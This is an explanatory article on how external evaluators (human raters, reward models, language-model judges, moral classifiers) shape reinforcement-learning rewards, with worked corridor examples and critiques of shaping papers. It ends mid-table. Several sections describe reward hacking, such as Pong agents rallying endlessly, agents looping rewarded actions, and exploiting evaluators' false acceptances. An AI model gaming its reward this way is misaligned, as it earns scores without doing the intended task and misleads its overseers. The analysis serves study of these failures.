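# Changing a learning agent's reward with an external evaluator: language-model rewards, preferences and shaping signals

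## Rewards, evaluators and the places where an evaluator can act

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make later rewards larger. Whoever controls the reward therefore has a good deal of control over how the agent comes to behave. In the standard setup, the reward comes from the agent's environment, for example as the score in a game. Some or all of it can also come from an evaluator outside the agent: a person pressing a key, a classifier, a network trained on people's ratings, or a language model that reads the agent's output and grades it. Developers now train most chat models partly with such evaluators, because no environment automatically scores the quality of an answer.

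### A corridor with a key and a door

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, with a key in cell 1 and a locked door in cell 5. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next, which here is the agent's cell and whether it holds the key. The *actions* are to step left, step right, pick up the key and open the door. The *reward* is 1 when the door opens, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes that rule.

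The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its future rewards. Each reward shrinks by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The quickest solution takes eight actions (two steps left, pick up, four steps right, open). With γ = 0.9, its return from the start is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The *action value*, or *Q-value*, of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. If the agent plays perfectly from its second move on, stepping left from the starting cell has a Q-value of 0.48, and stepping right has a Q-value of 0.39 because it wastes two moves. An agent that had these values would only need to pick the action with the largest one in each state.

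Finding them is the hard part. An untrained agent moves at random and gets zero reward until it happens to do everything in the right order. This takes at most a few minutes of computing in a corridor, but it may never happen in a large game. That is one reason to add an evaluator that can reward the agent when it picks up the key.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same vocabulary applies to chat models. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, and γ is commonly 1.

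### Five ways to intervene

First, an evaluator can replace the reward. The agent no longer receives the 1 for opening the door and learns only from the evaluator's marks. This works where nobody can write the goal down as a formula, but if the evaluator gives high marks to the wrong behavior, the agent is trained to do it, and no other reward corrects the mistake.

Adding to the reward is more cautious. The general form is

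R′ = R + λF

where R is the environment's reward, F is the evaluator's score for what the agent has just done and λ is a weight that fixes how much the score counts. Suppose the evaluator pays F = 1 whenever the agent picks up the key, with λ = 0.5. The quickest solution is now worth 0.88, and the first payment comes after three actions where it used to come after eight. Suppose also that the agent can drop the key. It can then pick the key up and drop it for ever, which is worth about 2.13, and the door stays shut. Potential-based shaping, in which the added term is the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the present one, closes this loophole by taking the bonus back when the agent drops the key.

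Added rewards can help a great deal when they encourage the right behaviour. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, describe an early case in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The task gave a reward only on arrival, so they added one for cycling towards the goal, and the agent learned faster.

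Some papers, such as *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), use "reward shaping" for replacing the task reward as well as adding to it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because classical shaping keeps the original task reward as the standard for judging the result, while replacement removes that standard from training.

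Many evaluators find it hard to score behaviour with numbers, but they can compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. A reward model, a network trained to reproduce these choices, then assigns a number to every new piece of behaviour, including the majority that the evaluator never sees.

A person or a language model can also write the reward function as code. For the corridor, it might be a two-line program that gives a reward of 1 for an open door and 0.1 for touching the key for the first time. Whoever writes it judges once, before training, and the program then computes the rewards during training. Any misjudgement stays in the code throughout training, though other people can read it there.

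The remaining method, policy shaping, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses actions. One version, which *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) takes from earlier work by Griffith and colleagues, multiplies the agent's own probability for each action by the probability, inferred from a person's criticism, that the action is correct. It then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. If the agent in the corridor would step left with probability 0.3 and right with 0.7, and the probabilities inferred from the criticism are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, and the agent steps left with probability 0.63.

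### From key presses to language models

People rewarded agents by hand before any model did. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, a person trained an agent in a virtual kitchen, and the program added the person's signal to the environment's reward. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed a different arrangement called *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. A model learns to predict the trainer's approval for any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent never uses the environment's reward.

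Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent also does not add up future approval. The reasoning is that a person who approves of a move has already thought about where it leads, so their approval reflects the move's long-run merit. The agent does not treat silence as feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tried this with volunteers, at least a quarter of whom could not program. Nine people used two keys on a keyboard to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, far more than any earlier learning program had managed so soon. But the best automatic method in the comparison cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games, while most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because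 they did not think they could improve the agent further. On a second task, Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them. Agents with the best trainers beat a well-tuned learning algorithm on this task, and agents with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than it.

Agents thus learned faster at first from human approval, but eventually performed better with the environment's reward. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of combining the task's own reward with human approval, using two models of approval from the earlier Mountain Car sessions. One method used R′ = R + λF, with a λ that shrank by 2% after every episode and so halved about every 34 episodes. Another, a form of policy shaping, added the predicted approval to the Q-values only when choosing an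 action and did not use it to update them.

Policy shaping performed best overall. This fits the view in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) that policy shaping outperforms reward shaping because it does not interfere with the reward function. But the added reward also beat both the learning algorithm alone and the typical human-trained agent, in final performance and in total reward over the run. In all three of the most reliable methods, the human influence faded as training went on. This fading may matter more than where the influence enters, though a single task with two human models is too little evidence to be sure.

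None of this scales to an agent that needs thousands of hours of practice, because nobody will watch for that long. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around the problem with comparisons and a reward model. Three processes run side by side. The agent practises and tries to maximise the reward model's predictions. The program picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from that practice and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model then trains on all the answers so far. It fits them with the formula

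P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A, and with a two-point lead the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these chances match the person's choices as closely as possible.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought agents close to the performance of those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert it never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are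 confusing. The method also worked for a task that had no reward function, when a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

When a person only has to say which option is better, a language model can do it instead. Yang and colleagues describe two versions for chat models: AI feedback, which replaces human preferences with a language model's, and a judge, which is a language model prompted to score the output directly. Language models also assist agents in games and robotics. In *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024) found 24 studies that had combined reinforcement learning with language models by the end of 2023. In one group of these studies, the language model shapes the reward, generates goals or serves as part of the policy.

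### Who sets the standard, who judges, who checks

"Human oversight" can mean three things in such a system, which are best considered separately. Someone decides what counts as good. Someone or something judges each instance against that standard. Someone may also check the evaluator by comparing its judgements, or their results, with an independent measure.

In the TAMER experiments, the researchers set the standard for judging moves by telling the trainers to aim for the highest score in the task. The trainers judged the agent's moves by pressing keys, and after they stopped, the agent relied only on a model of their approval. The researchers used the task's own reward, which the agent ignored, to check the results.

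Christiano and colleagues separated the roles further. The researchers wrote a description of one or two sentences for each task. Contractors judged a small sample of the behaviour, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the reward model scored all of it. On the standard tasks, the researchers could check the outcome independently against the true reward. They had designed the method for tasks like the backflip, which had no true reward and so could not be checked this way. For the backflip, they chose the goal, made the comparisons themselves and offered videos as evidence.

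Using a language model as the judge mostly changes who applies the standard. A person can still write the standard, as a prompt or a list of criteria. But if no person reads most of the judgements, testing the model becomes much more important.

### How evaluators go wrong

An evaluator that passes or fails answers can reward a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or reject a right one (a *false rejection*). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives examples of both. Researchers have got language-model judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

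Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If its mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, then a right answer earns more than a wrong one, on average, by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

An evaluator that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has J = 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator. Right answers still earn more reward on average, but by a smaller margin. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers earn more on average.

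That calculation assumes *random error*, meaning mistakes with no pattern that the agent could learn. The standard example is a tired contractor who presses the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their model never gives a preference a probability above 95%.

*Systematic error* follows a recognisable feature of the situation or the answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), for example, a judge rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with it then refused such questions in general. Single wrong verdicts hardly carried over to new questions. Averaging a judge's scores over several runs reduces the error that fluctuates from run to run but leaves the systematic error unchanged (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*,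 2026).

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an evaluator's errors matters more than their rate. The worst case is a systematic false acceptance that the agent can learn to trigger, because training then reinforces the behaviour that triggers it. This leads to *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The agent that keeps dropping its key is a simple example. Christiano and colleagues saw reward hacking in the video game Pong when they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. The model captured part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced extremely long rallies of the same repeated strokes. Their remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons while the agent learned, so that the reward model also trained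 on the behaviour it had encouraged.

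## Bonuses from language that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus for progress helps only if the agent has to make progress to earn it. In the corridor, suppose the designer adds 0.2 for every step towards the door and nothing for a step away from it. Fetching the key and opening the door then earns a return of 0.98, while walking straight to the door without the key and pacing back and forth in front of it forever earns 1.15, so an agent that maximises its return never opens the door. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to the form of the bonus and proved that potential-based shaping avoids them.

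### The theorem and why it holds

The designer first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. This can be any estimate of how promising the state is, for example its closeness to a goal or the number of subgoals the agent has already reached. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. According to the theorem, the policies that are best with this bonus are exactly the policies that are best without it.

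The proof adds up the bonuses over n steps, discounting each one like any other reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so the two cancel. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping* sum. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as γⁿ does. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their order stays the same.

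If the pacing agent's potential is 0.2 times the cell number, a step from cell 4 to cell 5 gives a bonus of 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the step back gives −0.28. The total bonus for pacing forever is −0.6. It is also −0.6 for fetching the key, provided the potential counts as zero once the door is open. The agent opens the door because 0.48 − 0.6 is greater than the 0 − 0.6 it would get from pacing.

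*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) describes this as a guarantee that no cycle through states yields a net benefit. Bahrpeyma argues for more careful wording, because single steps in a loop can still earn positive bonuses. For example, with a potential of −1 everywhere, every step earns a bonus of 0.1. But the agent would collect the same total by doing anything else, so looping gives it no advantage.

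Bahrpeyma also sets out the theorem's converse, that any other bonus that depends only on the agent's transitions will change the best policy in some task. A designer who knows nothing about a task's rewards and dynamics therefore has no other safe option, apart from rescaling the whole reward. A constant weight λ leaves the best policy unchanged, since λΦ is itself a potential. If λ changes during an episode, the terms no longer cancel.

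### What happens when an episode ends

Researchers usually train agents in episodes of finite length, where the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the agent can influence which state it ends in. The term therefore depends on the agent's actions and can change which policy is best.

The standard remedy, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grześ, is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* deliberately leaves potentials on its end states because a bonus that can change the best policy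 may speed up learning more, and it relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the original best policy.

### An instruction as a potential

The proof holds wherever the potential comes from, so the potential can be derived from a sentence. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) tests this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. The paper uses 15 tasks set in the game's rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Each task has a written instruction, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

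Their evaluator, LEARN, is a small neural network. To train it, the researchers cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to describe them, which gave 6,870 usable descriptions. The network learned to predict whether a description belonged to a given mix of actions (how often each action occurred). While the agent practises, LEARN estimates the probability that the agent's mix of actions so far in the episode is related to the instruction. The potential is that probability minus the probability that the mix and the instruction are unrelated.

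This evaluator is very crude because it does not take the screen as input. The instruction about the skull therefore amounts to a preference for jumping and moving left, wherever the skull is. If the agent received the raw score at every step, it could collect reward indefinitely by jumping left into a wall. Giving the agent only the change in the score prevents this, because repeating the jumps then earns no further reward.

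Within 500,000 steps, agents with the language bonus completed an average of 1,529 episodes, 69% more than the 903 completed by agents without it, although the paper reports a 60% gain. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one and no different on three. The slower task is consistent with the theorem, which covers the best policy but not how long it takes to find it.

### Rankings that cancel out when the model is unsure

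A language model can judge a state directly if it gets a description of it in words. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach in grid worlds with keys and locked doors, and in three simulated robot tasks. Its main concern was that language models often rank states wrongly.

Lin and colleagues sample pairs of consecutive states, and a language model labels each move from the first state to the second as good or not, based on a description of the pair. A scoring network then learns from these rankings, using the same comparison formula as Christiano and colleagues. They reward the agent with the new state's score minus the old state's score, instead of the more usual choice, the score of the current state alone.

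This matters when the model contradicts itself. Suppose it ranks the same pair many times and prefers the second state in a share c of its answers. Training pushes the network's predicted preference towards c, and by the comparison formula the gap between the two scores then moves towards

log(c / (1 − c))

The gap is 1.39 at c = 0.8, 0.41 at c = 0.6, and zero at c = 0.5. Lin and colleagues prove the last case, where the model is guessing, so the two states get the same score and moving between them earns no bonus.

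In the grid worlds, where the correct rankings were known, GPT-4 ranked 98 to 100% of pairs correctly, depending on the layout. The larger Llama-3 model ranked 89 to 93% correctly, Mixtral 60 to 76%, and the smaller Llama-3 model 54 to 69%. With rankings from the two better models, agents trained on score differences learned fastest and ended with the highest reward. When either of the weaker models ranked each pair only once, agents failed on both layouts with locked doors, whether they received scores or score differences.

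Ranking each pair several times improved the agent's performance. In a simulation where rankings were only 60% accurate, the agent's average return was zero with one ranking per pair and close to the best possible with ten. With rankings from Mixtral, five queries per pair worked better than one in all four tasks tested.

However, the simulated errors were random by design, and asking again does not remove systematic error. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, c is 1 for the wrong state, and the scoring network learns its largest gaps there. Something like this may have happened with Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. The prompt was to compare its speed in consecutive states, and the weaker models then encouraged it to go faster instead of simply forward. On this task, rewarding the agent with the raw scores worked better than rewarding it with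 the differences.

Lin and colleagues present their reward as potential-based, but the theorem does not strictly cover it because they leave out the discount factor γ and replace the task's reward instead of adding to it. The second change is bigger. If the discounted difference in potential were the only reward and the final potential were zero, every policy would earn −Φ(s₀) and the agent would have nothing to learn from. Their agent can learn because the undiscounted differences add up to the score of the last state minus the score of the first, so the language model's ranking determines where the agent should end up.

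Leaving out γ also reopens a small loophole for an agent that discounts future rewards. If it moves to a state that scores higher by d and then moves back, it gains d and loses only γd, so with γ = 0.99 each round trip earns 1% of d. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues found that both kinds of reward led to reward hacking unless they also penalized the agent for every step. Their method was much less sensitive to the size of that penalty than raw scores were. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extends the method to teams by having the language model rank states from each agent's point of view, so that each agent gets credit for its own contribution.

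### Can the scores be arbitrarily wrong?

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make the strongest claim for this approach in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. They conclude that a language model's progress scores can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing the set of best policies, and that a bad score "can only slow learning". In their design, the model first writes a plan, a list of subgoals such as "go to the key". At each step it also estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. This estimate times a constant is the potential Φ(s, g), and the agent receives the resulting bonus on top of the task's reward.

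One test of whether bonuses based on potentials change the best policy uses a task with three states. Moving forward leads from the first state to the second, then to the third, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and leads back to the first state. With γ = 0.9, the best policy moves forward twice and is worth 0.9. Moving forward remains best with all four sets of potentials tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the final reward.

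One of their rows shows a gap in the argument. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy falls to 0.71. The formula for the sum of the bonuses gives the same figure:

0.9 − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) = 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71

Hounwanou and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting potential "plus a vanishing telescope tail". But the episode stops after two steps, so the tail is still 0.81. This doesn't change the best policy here, since the task has only one exit and the tail is extra reward for reaching it.

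A task with two exits behaves differently. This counterexample is not in the paper, but it uses only scores between 0 and 1, as the paper's prompt requires. The agent starts in a state with potential 0.5 and can leave in one step through either exit. Exit A is better, but the language model wrongly gives it a score of 0 and exit B a score of 1.

| | Exit A | Exit B |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0.5 |
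| Potential at the exit | 0 | 1 |
| Return with the bonus | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Return with the bonus if both exits have potential 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

With the leftover potential, the best policy takes the wrong exit. Setting both end potentials to zero corrects this, whatever the other scores are. Hounwanou and colleagues' proof assumes that the task never ends. Under that assumption, the agent would stay at exit B forever and lose 0.1 per step, and these losses would add up to exactly the 0.9 it had gained. A program that stops the episode at the exit never subtracts these losses, so the agent keeps the 0.9.

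Their proposition also allows any bounded potential, including negative ones, and with a negative potential it can fail even when there is only one exit. If the end state in their example has a potential of −20 and the other two states have 0, finishing is worth 0.9 − 16.2 = −15.3. Going back and forth between the first two states forever is worth −0.47, so the agent never finishes.

A second problem, which the paper does not discuss either, arises when the subgoal changes. Hounwanou and colleagues define the bonus as

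F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the old subgoal in both terms, and their algorithm computes it the same way. Suppose the agent completes subgoal g on arriving in s′ and the program moves on to g′. The agent has just received γΦ(s′, g), but the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′). These are different numbers, so they do not cancel. The completed subgoal typically scores close to 1 and the new one close to 0, which means that the agent keeps a payment of nearly 1, discounted, for every subgoal it ticks off.

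That bonus can be large enough to change the best policy. For example, an agent next to a door earns 1 for leaving through it, but the language model's plan has a pointless first subgoal of going to a window one step away. Each subgoal's potential Φ is 1 where that subgoal is complete and 0 elsewhere, the potential at the end of the episode is zero, as it should be, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Leaving at once is worth 1. Going to the window first earns a bonus of 0.9 and delays the reward by two steps, so it is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the first term uses the new subgoal, F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), the detour earns no bonus and is worth only 0.81, so the agent leaves at once.

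Pointless subgoals are common in practice. Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 20 grid-world tasks. Its plans contained eight subgoals on average, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the researchers' hand-written solutions.

Both problems are easy to fix, and with the fixes, wrong scores do not change the best policy, as the paper claims. The paper has no evidence on whether wrong scores slow the agent's learning. In its only experiment with a learning agent, the researchers switched the bonus off because scoring every step on their computers would have taken weeks, so the agent only received the plan as an extra input. It succeeded in 9% of episodes, compared with 28% for an ordinary agent, with three runs each and very wide error margins. The program never recognised any subgoal as complete, because it searched for phrases like "pick up" and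 the plans contained phrases like "Turn left to face east again".

### Slower learning can still mean failure

With the bonus, the Q-value of every action in state s under the best policy falls by Φ(s), as Bahrpeyma notes, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. In the simplest kind of Q-learning, where the program keeps a table of Q-values, adding the bonus has the same effect as leaving the reward alone and starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. The potential therefore affects learning speed by acting as a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent corrects with experience.

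A very good guess at the potential makes the task almost trivial. If the potential of every state in the corridor equals its true value, a step left from the start earns 0.9 × 0.53 − 0.48 = 0, and a step right earns 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.48 = −0.09. The agent can see the better move from a single step, without waiting for the door to open. A bad guess also takes effect immediately, sending the agent the wrong way until it has enough experience to correct the error. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

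*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) argues that rewarding an agent for partly following an instruction can keep it repeating behaviour that resembles the instruction but makes no progress on the task. Most language evaluators give a high score to a perfect match and a lower one to a partial match. If the instruction is "climb down the ladder and jump to the rope", an agent that jumps without climbing down still gets some reward.

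They tested this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Their baseline combined PPO, a standard learning algorithm that Goyal and colleagues had also used, with RND, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They then added rewards for following instructions from game forums. One version of these rewards came from a trained language-and-vision model. The other three came from a program that knew the correct path, which isolated the effect of partial matches from all other mistakes. The learning score in the table is the area under the learning curve, so higher values mean faster learning.

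| Agent | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | failed | 0% |
| PPO, rewards for full matches only | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO + RND (baseline) | 0.550 | 100% |
| Baseline, rewards for full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Baseline, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Baseline, rewards for steps in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Baseline, rewards from the trained model | 0.069 | 16.7% |

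Language rewards greatly improved the weak learner, which may be why earlier studies such as LEARN reported clear gains. The stronger learner did not improve significantly even with perfect matching, and the trained model severely hurt its performance. When instructions could be rewarded in any order, the agent kept collecting the reward for the last one, walking left to the door, without having fetched the key that opens it. Instructions can also rule out good solutions. For example, the baseline agent sometimes jumped straight off a cliff where the forum advice was to take the ladder.

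Huang and colleagues place these rewards in the potential-based family, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. However, they describe the rules in their simulation as giving a fixed reward for a match, and they don't mention subtracting it later. Part of the damage may therefore come from rewards that the theorem does not cover. The effect also varied between rooms, and in the easiest one agents with language rewards learned faster than the baseline. Still, the experiment shows that a guarantee about the best policy may be of little use in a run of limited length, because training can stop before an agent finds a key it would eventually have found.

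Evaluators that use images have similar problems. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) examined rewards from vision-language models, which compare what the agent sees with a written instruction. These models handle negation badly, so they reward the wrong behaviour, and they often accepted wrong behaviour during training. In a comparison of two simulated evaluators, the one that accepted wrong behaviour lowered the agent's final score more than the one that missed correct behaviour. This makes sense where the task's own reward is rare, because a missed reward leaves the agent no worse off than it would be without the evaluator, while a mistaken reward encourages it to continue the wrong behaviour.

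### Fading the bonus as the agent improves

If a bonus is mainly useful early on, the designer can withdraw it later. Knox and Stone had already found that the most reliable ways of using human approval were the ones in which it faded. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how researchers came to use fading in potential-based shaping. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the best policy, and proposed a method that shrinks the bonus to zero during training, so that at the end the agent learns from the task's reward alone.

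*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot arms with the help of a small vision-language model, which looks at frames from each attempt and fills in a fixed form about what went wrong. The system turns the completed form into a vector and compares it with the camera image at each step. It also measures how closely the image matches the goal. The agent earns a bonus when these similarities rise from one step to the next, with more weight on the moments that seem to have decided the attempt. The bonus applies only on steps where the task signals failure, and its weight falls as the success rate rises.

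Across ten tasks with fixed goals, LaGEA succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the best earlier method and 37% for an agent with only the task's reward. With random goals the figures were 70.4%, 64.6% and 49.8%, and on a second set of four tasks they were 51.7%, 44.2% and 34.2%. The abstract reports relative gains of 5.3%, 9% and 17% over the best earlier method, which are about 4, 6 and 7.5 percentage points. Each task had three to five runs. The fixed form of the comments seems to matter more. In a separate test on six tasks, agents succeeded 98.9% of the time with fixed-form comments and 78.9% with free-form ones.

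The theorem's guarantee does not apply to LaGEA, even though its bonus starts from potentials. To limit the bonus, LaGEA passes each difference in potential through tanh, a function that flattens large values. Suppose a robot lifts an object in ten small movements, each raising the potential by 0.1, and then drops it, which lowers the potential by 1. Without discounting or tanh, the differences add up to zero. With tanh at a scale of 1, the ten rises add 0.997 and the fall subtracts only 0.762, so the robot has a net gain of 0.235 each time it lifts and drops the object. Switching the bonus on and off within an episode also breaks the cancellation.

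Fading limits the damage, and the weight also falls when many steps in a batch earn a positive goal bonus, so an agent that kept lifting and dropping the object would gain less from doing so. But the weight never goes below a fixed positive minimum, so LaGEA, unlike Behboudian's method, never fully returns to the task's reward alone. The results suggest this is acceptable on these tasks, where the researchers could count successes independently of the evaluator.

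### A harmless bonus cannot repair a bad goal

The theorem guarantees that the bonuses don't change the goal set by the task's reward. This is useful if that reward is sound, because a language model can then make suggestions without anyone having to trust its judgement. There is no such guarantee when a language model writes the reward function freely.

A bonus that meets the theorem's conditions cannot correct a mistake in the task's reward, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the door in the corridor ought to stay shut, but the designer has put a reward of 1 on opening it. A language model that detects the mistake could give every state with the door open a very low score. If the bonus meets the theorem's conditions, the agent may take longer to learn to open the door, but opening it remains the best policy. To make the agent leave the door shut, the evaluator has to add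 a penalty that does not cancel out, and the designer then has to rely on the evaluator being right. Classifiers that penalise immoral actions in games work this way.

The guarantee also does not help when the task has no reward of its own, as with most of what people ask of a chat model. If a potential-based bonus is the only reward, every policy is equally good. To teach such a model anything, an evaluator must be able to change which behaviour is best, so its mistakes can change that too.

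## Moral classifiers that penalise actions in text games

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open window" or "take sword". The game awards points for solving puzzles and making progress, and it often deducts nothing when the player robs or hurts somebody. Training on those points gives an agent no incentive to avoid theft, and adding a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot fix this. To stop the agent from stealing, an evaluator has to change which behaviour earns the most reward or override the agent's choices.

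Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried both on Jiminy Cricket, a suite of 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. Students on the team spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking morally significant actions. Each of their 3,712 annotations records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1. The immorality score for an episode is the sum of these numbers for all bad actions towards others. The games often reward immoral actions, which make up 17.2% of the moves that earn points in walkthroughs by human experts.

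### A classifier that reads one short sentence

Hendrycks and colleagues used the annotations only to measure results, because nobody could label every action an agent takes in a realistic setting. During training, a separate classifier provided the moral judgements.

A small language model, GPT-2, trained on records of people playing other text games, suggests commands for the current scene. A Q-learning network then estimates each command's value, Q, and the agent picks a command at random with probability proportional to exp(Q). In each game, the agent trains for 15,000 steps from each of five starting points, spaced along the expert's route so that it also encounters later scenes.

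The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model that the researchers trained further on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this dataset. Many of its examples come in pairs that differ by a few words. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) reproduces a pair in which someone paints a room red with either Alex's favourite paint or Alex's blood. For each candidate command in a game, the classifier receives only the word "I" followed by the command, such as "I take sword." It scores how immoral the action is, and the program flags the command if the score is above 0.39.

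The classifier gets 90.4% of the ordinary ETHICS test questions right, but only 63.4% of a harder set chosen to defeat superficial cues, where guessing would get 50%. In the games, when one candidate command is immoral and another is not, it gives the immoral one the higher score 72.5% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flags 10% of the permissible commands. Setting it this way uses a little information from the annotations, which they otherwise used only for scoring.

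### A small fine and a near-total ban

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two ways of using the flag. The first is a reward penalty, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent takes a flagged action. The second is policy shaping, which here lowers the flagged action's Q-value when the agent chooses:

Q′ = Q − 10 if the action is flagged, and Q′ = Q otherwise

Policy shaping deters flagged commands much more strongly than the reward penalty does. Suppose the agent is choosing between two commands with equal Q-values, one of which is flagged. With policy shaping, it picks the flagged command about once in 22,000 times. With the reward penalty, the flagged command's Q-value eventually falls by 0.5, and the agent still picks it 38% of the time. If a theft earns five points, a half-point penalty still leaves the agent with a net gain.

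The penalty also takes time to work, because the agent has to commit a theft before it can learn that theft is penalised. Policy shaping applies from the first step and kept the rate of immoral actions below the ordinary agent's throughout training.

The table gives averages over all 25 games. In the oracle rows, the game's own annotations take the place of the classifier.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
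|---|---|---|
| Random choice among candidates | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Game reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
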